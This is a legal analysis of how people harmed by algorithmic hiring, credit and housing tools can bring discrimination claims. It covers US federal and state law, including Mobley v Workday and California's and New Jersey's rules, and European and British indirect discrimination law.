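Neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. How much that helps a plaintiff depends on whether her right to sue comes from Congress or from a regulation:

| Claim | What federal agencies can end | What private people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex discrimination in employment | Investigations, lawsuits by the EEOC and the Uniform Guidelines | The right to sue after filing a charge |
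| Age discrimination in employment | Investigations and lawsuits by the EEOC | The right to sue 60 days after filing a charge, though courts disagree about job applicants |
| Housing | HUD's investigations and its regulation | The right to sue without first complaining to HUD |
| Credit | Examinations of lenders and the old regulation | An argument from the Act's own wording, which the Supreme Court has never tested |
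| Programmes that receive federal money | The disparate impact rule itself | Claims of intentional discrimination |
| Unfair business practices | All enforcement by the FTC | Nothing under this law, which never let consumers sue |

State officials can continue too, and fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would, according to NFHA (2026).

Agencies can still weaken private claims by issuing interpretations or rules that give defendants a defence. Title VII gives an employer a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The June opinion does not qualify because it came from the Justice Department, and withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would leave employers with nothing to rely on. But if the EEOC published its own interpretation adopting the three corrections, an employer that relied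 on it when choosing a model might defeat a private suit without proving that the model was valid. The credit statute has a similar defence for lenders that comply in good faith with a CFPB rule. A lender could therefore claim protection for decisions made under the April rule even if the groups that sued in May get it overturned.

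## Claims under state anti-discrimination law

State law does not change when a federal agency stops enforcing disparate impact. Nearly every state has its own anti-discrimination statute, which its own agency enforces and its own courts interpret. These statutes often cover more than the federal ones. Title VII applies to employers with fifteen or more workers, while California's employment law applies to those with five or more and Illinois's applies to most employers with at least one. Several states have also adopted rules that explicitly mention automated systems.

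### The California claims in Mobley

In their later complaints, the *Mobley* plaintiffs added claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Many of the people they want to represent live in other states, and Judge Lin dismissed the first version of these claims because it did not connect the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, trains and operates its tools at its California headquarters, and that the scoring and rejection of applications start there.

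On 22 June 2026 the judge let the amended claims proceed. According to Maatman and colleagues, she reasoned that a state is not applying its law outside its borders when it regulates conduct inside them, wherever the rejected worker lives. She also rejected Workday's argument that an agent can be liable only if the employer it serves is liable, because under FEHA an agent is liable for its own conduct. If an Ohio hospital uses Workday's software to reject a nurse in Ohio, the nurse may have a California claim against Workday even if California law does not reach the hospital. The nurse would have no such claim against a vendor that built and ran its software in Texas.

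At a hearing a week earlier, Judge Lin had called Workday's position "odd". According to Law360, she thought it would perversely subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". If the applicant's location determines which law applies, a vendor that screens people everywhere has to comply with every state's law.

The federal trial judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Workday told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else". The link to California would weaken if the evidence showed that recruiters in other states made the decisions. California's appeals courts, whose interpretation of FEHA is final, could also disagree with the judge's reading.

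The California claims matter most to older applicants. FEHA forbids employers to refuse to hire a person because of age, and it does not use the phrase "his employees", which has complicated applicants' claims under the federal age statute. California's legislature has also declared that disparate impact claims are available in age cases. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday on the federal statute, the age collective will end. Its members could try to continue under California law, but only as a class action, which is harder to certify than a collective.

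### Raines and the liability of agents

Judge Lin relied on a case about a medical questionnaire for the point about agents. Kristina Raines was offered a job as a food service aide on condition that she passed a screening by U.S. Healthworks, whose form asked about things such as venereal disease, hair loss and haemorrhoids. Raines alleged that when she declined to give the date of her last menstrual period, the examination ended and the employer withdrew its offer. A federal judge dismissed her FEHA claim against U.S. Healthworks, holding that the Act did not make an employer's agents liable. The Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether a business acting as an employer's agent could be directly liable.

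In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), Justice Jenkins held for a unanimous court that a company acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under FEHA. The statute defines an employer to include "any person acting as an agent of an employer, directly or indirectly", and a company counts as a person. The main obstacle was *Reno v. Baird* (1998), where the same court had refused to hold supervisors personally liable under those words. Jenkins reasoned that a lawsuit could ruin a supervisor, whereas a company that performs one task for many clients can pay for legal advice and negotiate over who bears the cost of a claim. Such a company is also best placed to correct a practice across an industry, as is a vendor whose model thousands of employers use.

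To be liable, an agent must at a minimum have at least five employees and carry out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf. The court left open whether smaller agents might also be liable.

The decision also helps plaintiffs on control, the weakest part of the federal theory against vendors. U.S. Healthworks argued that an agent acts under its principal's control, so the principal should be responsible. Jenkins answered that the common law of agency was "not determinative" because the question was what the statute meant. But the court expressly left open whether the employer's degree of control matters, so Workday can still raise the point.

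### California's regulations on automated decisions

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the regulations under FEHA, has since applied the Act to automated systems in detail. Its *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives 1 October 2025 as the date the new rules took effect. Its *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines such a system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The definition includes games that measure reaction time, software that searches CVs for patterns, and tools that steer job advertisements to particular groups. It excludes spreadsheets and similar software unless they make the decision themselves.

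Because the definition includes the word "facilitates," it covers a tool that ranks applicants even if a person always chooses among them. This matters because vendors often say that their product only informs a recruiter. The regulations also define an agent to include anyone who uses an automated system to perform a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants. Mobley's federal claims survived on a similar theory.

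The regulations mostly restate existing law on the elements of a claim, including the business necessity defence. An older regulation, which the Council did not change, defines business necessity strictly, as an overriding purpose that makes the practice necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business. But it also describes an alternative as one that would serve that purpose "equally well", so the model that found 278 good employees instead of 280 might not qualify as an alternative in California.

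Two differences from federal law help older applicants. The regulations take their definition of adverse impact from the Uniform Guidelines and apply it to every characteristic that FEHA protects, including age, so the four-fifths rule has official standing in California age claims but not in federal ones. The employer also has to prove business necessity for a disparity by age, while under the federal statute it has to prove only a reasonable factor other than age. Because the Council adopted the 1978 text as state law, the Guidelines would probably still apply in California even if the EEOC rescinded them.

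The Council also provided that, in any claim or defence, a court may consider evidence of bias testing "or the lack of evidence", including how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. The rules do not require testing, although Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues list such a requirement among the rules' effects in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes the rules better, because a plaintiff can use an employer's failure to test as evidence.

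It is unclear how much weight testing should carry. A sincere effort to avoid bias cannot excuse a disparity that the employer fails to justify. If an employer tested its model, found that group B passed at 0.67 times group A's rate, and changed nothing, the test would hurt the employer's case. The rule also fits awkwardly with the privilege that protected Workday's bias tests. An employer that keeps its results privileged has no evidence of testing to offer, but California's evidence code bars courts from drawing any inference from a claim of privilege.

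The record-keeping rules may help plaintiffs most. Employers must now keep hiring records for four years instead of two, while the federal minimum for most private employers is one year. These records include the data a system used, the scores it produced and any data used to customise it for that employer. Employers must also keep a record of each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. An expert with both sets of records could calculate selection rates without estimating race from surnames. However, the rules do not require employers to record applicants' ages, and they do not expressly require anyone to keep the model itself.

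Orrick's *California’s New AI Employment Rules* (2025) concludes that the regulations do not materially expand the duty not to discriminate and mainly add record-keeping requirements. That conclusion is fair for most claims. The regulations also usefully clarify that a puzzle or game that reveals a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry, the kind of violation Raines alleged. An applicant could challenge such a game without group statistics.

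### New Jersey's disparate impact rules

New Jersey's disparate impact rules are more detailed than California's and reach well beyond employment. New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) reports the state's position that the rules "do not create additional liability". Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) agrees that they largely codify a three-step test from the state's supreme court. Even so, the rules settle several questions that federal courts answer differently or not at all.

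New Jersey's disparate impact rules cover much more than federal law does, applying to housing, lending, contracting and places of public accommodation as well as jobs. Shoppers wrongly flagged by a pharmacy's facial recognition system could bring a disparate impact claim there, whereas under federal law they depended on the Federal Trade Commission. The state also protects tenants' lawful sources of income, including housing vouchers, so a tenant in Mary Louis's position could sue as a voucher holder without having to show that the score disadvantaged Black renters. Jaworski and Bernstein (2026), in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*, point out that lenders also remain exposed to disparate impact claims, despite the federal retreat.

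A plaintiff needs empirical evidence to prove a disparity, and anecdotes alone are not enough. Applicants' selection rates would be sufficient, and surveys like the one in *Huskey* are also relevant. If the defendant has approved or announced a policy that will "predictably" cause a disparity, the plaintiff can sue before anyone is harmed. For example, if a landlord announced in March that it would start using a tenant score in June, tenants could sue in April with figures from other buildings.

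Under the rules, an employer's "entire screening and interview process" is also open to review. In the earlier example, four tools used in sequence each passed older applicants at 90% of the rate for younger ones. Under the federal age statute, a plaintiff would have to challenge each tool separately, but in New Jersey she has a good argument for challenging the combined ratio of 66%.

An employer must then prove that the practice has a demonstrable relationship to successful performance and measures fitness for the specific job. An employer would struggle to meet that standard with a model that only predicts which CVs recruiters used to like. Like California, New Jersey adopts the Uniform Guidelines and applies them to every protected characteristic.

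At the third step, the plaintiff's alternative must achieve the same interest, but the rules do not require it to do so equally well. The employer that would lose two good hires out of 280 therefore has a weaker argument here than in California. In housing, the defendant must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, which it can do by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice. This comes close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues proposed, and it avoids much of the difficulty of proving a negative. A landlord that bought the first tenant score it was offered would have little evidence to offer.

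An employer or landlord that relies on a vendor must take reasonable steps to ensure the vendor's system complies with the law, but the rules do not make those steps a defence. The rules also warn about models trained on data about an employer's current staff. If most of a company's employees are white men, such a model might give a woman a lower score because her CV mentions "women's field hockey" instead of football.

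Anyone who claims to be aggrieved can complain to the Division or sue directly in the state's Superior Court. The attorney general and several other officials can do the same.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI. An employer violates the Act if it uses AI in recruitment, hiring or other listed decisions and that use "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must give notice that they are using AI.

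The word "effect" shows that a plaintiff does not have to prove intent. The provision does not include any language on business necessity or alternatives, so a plaintiff could argue that any disparity is enough for liability. A court would more likely read the usual defence into the word "discrimination", since otherwise an employer could be liable for using a model that accurately measured something essential to the work.

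The drafting also repeats a problem from the federal age statute. The provision mentions recruitment and hiring but protects "employees", and the Act's definition of that word covers people who perform services for pay and applicants for apprenticeships, without mentioning ordinary job applicants. An employer could therefore argue, as one did successfully in *Kleber*, that the provision does not protect job applicants. That argument should fail here, because a ban on discriminatory AI in recruitment would do little if it excluded the people being recruited.

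A more serious gap is that the provision may not cover vendors. It binds employers, and the Illinois definition of an employer lacks the "any agent" language that made Workday a possible defendant under federal and California law. The same Act names an employer's agents in its ban on sexual harassment, which suggests that the legislature knew how to include them. An Illinois applicant may therefore have to sue employers one at a time rather than the vendor.

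The ban on zip codes is easier to use against an employer whose model includes them. A plaintiff would still have to show that the zip code served as a proxy, a term the Act does not define. California's regulations define it as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. The amendment creates no special procedure for these claims, so a rejected applicant would normally file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights before going to court.

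Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, provides that an employer's use of automated decision technology is no defence to a discrimination complaint. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* gives its effective date as 1 October 2026. Employers never had a recognised defence that a machine made the decision, just as Duke Power could not have defended itself by blaming its tests. Mills therefore overstates the change in calling this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. The provision may still spare plaintiffs from having to argue that no such defence exists.

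SB 5 also lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider bias testing, in wording very similar to California's. Lawyers disagree about whether courts and the commission must do so. Shipman & Goodwin's *Connecticut’s AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* says they "may", while Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* says the law directs them to. Neither treats good testing as a complete defence.

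From 1 October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants the trade name of the hiring tool, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Mobley had to guess much of this from the timing of his rejections. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, and employers get 60 days to correct a violation, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. Ogletree Deakins notes that individuals can still sue over discriminatory hiring.

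### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

State enforcers can use existing statutes to challenge AI models. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, settled with Earnest, a student loan company, over alleged violations of consumer protection and fair lending laws. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* reports her allegation that Earnest's AI models and manual underwriting had a disparate impact on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

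One disputed input was the "Cohort Default Rate", which measures the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Suppose two applicants have the same income and credit history, but one attended a college with a default rate of 12% and the other a college with a rate of 3%. A model that uses the rate can score the first applicant lower because more of that college's former students defaulted. If Black and Hispanic borrowers more often attended colleges with high rates, the input produces a disparity even if it also helps predict default.

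In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says that Earnest agreed to stop using this variable, drop a "Knockout Rule" based on immigration status, and adopt written policies and a governance structure for its use of AI. No court ruled on whether the variable was justified, so the settlement is weak authority for other plaintiffs. But the attorney general can demand documents before filing a case, which a rejected borrower cannot do.

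Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, stresses that Massachusetts relied on existing statutes. The state's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, invokes its ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The allegations also drew on federal fair lending law. Because the CFPB's 2026 rule rejects disparate impact in credit, a similar case would now have to rely more on state law.

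### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 sought to regulate AI systems before they caused harm. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and left enforcement to the attorney general. The legislature postponed the Act and then overhauled it through SB 26-189, which became law in mid-May 2026 and still regulates employment decisions, among other uses. Mills describes the current law as requiring "reasonable care", but that may be true only of the original.

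An employer that tested its model thoroughly might satisfy a duty of care and still owe compensation under disparate impact law for an unjustified disparity. It might also breach the duty by failing to test, even if the model turned out to treat every group alike. Colorado's older anti-discrimination statute is therefore the more natural basis for a claim by someone whom a model has already rejected.

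### Whether federal law can override state claims

The White House has pressed for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state rules. Executive Order 14281 told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law already preempts state disparate impact liability, and an order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order cancels a state statute, which would take an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Mills, writing in late November 2026, still described a patchwork of state and local requirements with no federal AI hiring law.

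A ban on state AI laws would not necessarily block most of these claims, because California's FEHA and New Jersey's statute apply to every selection practice, whether an employer uses a neural network or a paper test. The Illinois provision is more vulnerable to such a ban because it specifically regulates AI.

The existing federal statutes also mostly preserve state claims. Title VII leaves state discrimination law in force unless it requires or permits something that Title VII forbids, and the federal credit statute preserves state laws that give applicants greater protection. An employer could invoke the Title VII exception by arguing that choosing a model for its smaller racial gap is disparate treatment, as the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning implies. A state rule that penalised the employer for refusing to choose that model would then require what Title VII forbids. Under *Hayden*,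 this argument should fail, because the chosen model treats every applicant alike.

The constitutional challenge to disparate impact threatens state race claims more than a narrow interpretation of Title VII would. If the Supreme Court read Title VII narrowly, state courts could still read their own statutes broadly, but a ruling that the equal protection guarantee forbids governments to impose liability for unintended racial disparities would bind the states as well.

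## Indirect discrimination in European and British law

In Europe, claimants usually challenge an unintended disparity as indirect discrimination. European Union law and Britain's Equality Act 2010 both forbid a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant can objectively justify it. As with disparate impact, the claimant does not have to prove intent. Britain borrowed the idea from *Griggs* for its Sex Discrimination Act of 1975.

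The EU rules come from several directives, which each member state must write into its own law. They forbid discrimination by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All of these grounds apply to employment, expressly including recruitment. An older job applicant in the EU therefore avoids the argument about the word "employees" that threatens the age collective in *Mobley*.

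The directives cover less outside employment. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, points out that they do not prohibit discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the sale of goods and services, though national laws can go further. Race has the widest protection. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) applies the rules to a store whose pricing disadvantages Roma customers. A ride-hailing company that charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods could therefore have to justify its fares in Europe, whereas no American disparate impact statute covers the trip.

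European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy the disputed rule, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, doubted that this difference was large enough for indirect discrimination. The Court was less demanding in *CHEZ* (2015), where a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said that "no particular degree of seriousness is required" for indirect discrimination. The difference between the imagined employer's selection rates of 50% and 35% would very probably be large enough, but nobody can say in advance whether a difference between 50% and 46% would be.

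### The proportionality test

Once a claimant has shown a disadvantage, the defendant must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". The test goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a German department store that kept most part-time staff, who were mainly women, out of its pension scheme. Britain's Act asks for "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", which courts read in much the same way. Suppose the employer with 1,500 applicants has to defend its first model, which advanced 30% of group A and 20% of group B:

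1. **Legitimate aim.** The employer must identify a real need that has nothing to do with discrimination. Finding people who will do the job well qualifies. Under the Court of Appeal's decision in *Heskett* (2020), a British employer cannot rely on saving money alone, but it can rely on a need to live within its means.
2. **Suitability.** The model must actually serve the aim. A validation study is the obvious evidence, and the defence fails here if the scores do not predict performance.
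3. **Necessity.** The employer must show that no less harmful means would serve the aim as well. The alternative model, which advanced 24% of group B and found 278 good employees instead of 280, becomes relevant at this step.

A court may then weigh the harm against the aim. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court that, even if no milder measure would have worked, it had to ask whether the disadvantage was out of proportion to the company's aims.

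The main difference from the American three-step test is that the defendant, not the claimant, must address alternatives. A European employer must rule out a less discriminatory alternative as part of its justification, and will struggle to do so if it never compared versions of its model. This requirement resembles the duty to search that Black and colleagues proposed for American companies. The two lost hires also count for less in Europe. The employer can argue that the alternative does not serve its aim equally well, but a court can still weigh those hires against the twenty more people from group B who would advance.

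This flexibility makes outcomes uncertain. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a standard than a rule, because the result depends on all the circumstances of a case.

EU law has no such open-ended defence for direct discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate treatment, except on grounds of age. Xenidis cites a Finnish tribunal that found direct discrimination when a lender scored a customer partly on gender, language and age. A model that uses a proxy is harder to classify. Xenidis expects courts to assess the use of postcodes, for example, as possible indirect discrimination unless they find the proxy "inextricably" linked to a protected ground, as pregnancy is to sex.

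### Danfoss, Meister and the burden of proof

A rejected applicant in Europe knows as little about the model as Mobley did. EU law helps her by splitting the burden of proof. She must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove there was none. The Court of Justice has twice considered how far a defendant's secrecy helps establish those facts.

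In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements, using criteria that the law report, ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), describes as "known only to employer". Men earned 6.85% more than women on average, but no woman could tell why her supplement was lower. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. It drew on an earlier recruitment case, in which it had objected that secrecy "prevented any form of supervision by the national court", as quoted in a summary by a Czech government office, Odbor kompatibility s právem ES.

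The same reasoning applies to an undisclosed model. Suppose a works council learns that a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, and the vendor refuses to explain how the tool works. The employer should then have to prove that the tool does not discriminate, and the vendor's secrecy would not excuse it from doing so. But the claimants in *Danfoss* had average pay figures, which are far easier for colleagues to collect than selection rates are for rejected applicants. A vendor that publishes its list of inputs could also argue that its system is not *totally* opaque.

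Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in her forties, had no statistics to support her discrimination claim. She had twice applied to a German company for a job whose requirements she appeared to meet. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) that she had no right to that information, but that a refusal to grant any access to it could be one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in 2013 because it found too little other evidence to support that presumption.

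An applicant assessed by a secret model would therefore need to combine the employer's refusal to disclose information about it with other evidence. She might show that she met the published requirements and that independent tests of the same product produced lower scores for people who share her protected characteristic.

British tribunals are at least as cautious. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Black postman with computing qualifications had applied without success for more than thirty technical and managerial posts at Royal Mail. The company did not call as witnesses the people who had rejected him, but the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from their absence. The postman alleged direct discrimination, but the same statutory rule on the burden of proof also governs indirect claims.

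### Essop and the model nobody can explain

British law makes causation much easier for claimants to prove. The Home Office required some staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion. A 2010 report found that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate, but nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to establish the reason, but the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017). Claimants must prove that the practice caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves, but they do not have to explain why it did. Lady Hale noted that the reason may be something lawful or outside the employer's control, and that claimants commonly rely on statistics.

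An applicant from group B who scored 0.46 would therefore have to prove that the model passes her group at a lower rate and that it rejected her. She would not have to work out whether her postcode or an employment gap was the cause. After *Essop*, a defendant is also unlikely to succeed by arguing that it did not create the inequality behind the disparity, although that argument has had some success in American housing cases.

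A claimant can still lose if the practice did not cause her own failure. The Supreme Court gave the example of candidates who did not prepare for the test or did not finish it. The employer can also defeat the claim by justifying the practice. In a case heard with *Essop*, a Muslim prison chaplain showed that a pay scale based on length of service disadvantaged Muslims, because the Prison Service had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries until 2002. He lost because the Prison Service had justified its gradual move to a shorter scale.

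An employer that cannot explain its model is in a worse position at this stage. It might prove with a validation study that the model works, but it will struggle to show that no less discriminatory alternative exists if it does not know what causes the gap.

### The Bologna ruling on Deliveroo

The best-known European judgment against an algorithm concerned Deliveroo riders in Italy. In December 2019, three trade unions asked a Bologna court to examine how the company let riders book work sessions. Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* explains that an algorithm called Frank scored riders for reliability and participation, and that those with the highest scores chose their sessions first. Riders could lose points for missing a session they had not cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, the algorithm did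 not distinguish riders who were ill or on strike from those who simply failed to turn up.

On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that this was indirect discrimination. Every rider faced the same rule, but it put those who went on strike at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some work injuries and for faults in its app, so the court regarded its indifference to other reasons as a deliberate choice. The company also could not rebut the unions' case because it failed to show the court how the algorithm worked. The protected ground was unusual because the EU directives do not mention strikes. In *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, Purificato agrees with the court that anti-discrimination law covers trade union activity.

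Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* reports that Deliveroo had to publish the court's order on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000 plus legal costs. IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company* adds that the court ordered changes to the algorithm, which ADAPT does not mention. Fava describes the algorithm as one Deliveroo had previously used, so there may have been little left to change.

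The unions won without figures comparing strikers with other riders, because the court inferred the disadvantage from the rule about 24 hours' notice. The court could do this because anyone could state the rule. If a trained model has no rule that anyone can state, claimants would normally need evidence of outcomes.

### Decisions since 2025

Equality bodies, the public institutions that handle discrimination complaints, have made the most notable recent findings. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the campaign group Global Witness posted real vacancies in several countries and recorded who saw them. Men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male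 jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness produced these statistics without access to the model, but Meta, which had access, still had to answer them. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender, and it failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination.

On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job advertisements, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither institution can force Meta to comply, though CNN reports that a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings.

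The Dutch institute also decided in 2023 that the dating app Breeze had good reason to suspect that its algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users and had to prevent this (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

A French case could lead to a more authoritative ruling. Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule on the algorithm that the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to decide whom to investigate. La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal study in 2025 found the algorithm had discriminatory effects, and that CNAF released the source code on 15 January 2026. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, which could then decide how indirect discrimination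 applies to a scoring algorithm. The case was still pending in January 2026.

The best-known British dispute ended without a ruling in 2024, when Uber Eats settled with Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who had lost access to its app after facial recognition checks failed to verify him. British public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they act. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking it for racial and sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.

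### Rights to information and the AI Act

Most continental courts offer nothing as broad as American discovery, so claimants have turned to data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the duty to provide this information by leaving the final decision to its customer. Workday and SafeRent similarly failed to get the claims against them dismissed by arguing that their customers made the final decisions.

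In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

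Such an explanation covers one decision, whereas an indirect discrimination claim usually depends on many. If a lender tells an applicant that five more years at the same address would have changed the result, she can argue that this criterion disadvantages recent immigrants, but she does not know how many it excluded. A union could ask 500 applicants to request their own scores and pool the answers, but the volunteers might not be typical. The right to an explanation is also clearest when no human takes a real part in the decision.

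Britain kept a version of these rights after it left the EU, though the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions. Employment tribunals can order employers to disclose documents once a claim is under way. Until 2014, people could also send an employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw an inference if the employer did not reply.

The EU's AI Act should eventually produce more evidence. It treats systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and register the systems in an EU database. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Article 77 lets designated authorities, which can include equality bodies, demand this documentation and request technical tests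 if the documentation is not enough.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed most of these duties, which Xenidis says start in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, much of the evidence will exist only if companies produce it voluntarily.

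Even then, individual claimants will depend largely on equality bodies. Xenidis notes that the authorities supervising AI systems do not have to investigate individual complaints, and that complying with the AI Act does not establish compliance with anti-discrimination law. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts order disclosure and presume a causal link in some cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

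### Collective claims, remedies and missing data

Xenidis finds very few cases of algorithmic discrimination, and many of those rely on data protection law rather than discrimination law. *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports a recent example, in which drivers argue that Uber's system for setting pay breached privacy law and pushed down their earnings. Some countries let unions or equality bodies sue without identifying a victim, as the unions did in Bologna, but others do not. Britain has no opt-out class action for discrimination, so each rejected applicant must bring her own claim. National reforms may not change much. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises Germany's draft reform of its equality law for leaving out algorithmic discrimination.

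Remedies also vary, because the directives require effective penalties but let each country choose them. British tribunals can award unlimited compensation, but since 2015 they have been able to recommend changes only for the claimant's benefit. An employer could therefore pay a successful claimant and keep using the same model for everyone else.

Data on ethnicity are especially scarce. The GDPR restricts their use, and some countries, notably France, rarely collect them. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Xenidis is unsure whether equality bodies can rely on the same exception. The claimants in *Essop* could prove their case because the Home Office had pass rates by ethnic group, which claimants in a similar French case would probably lack.
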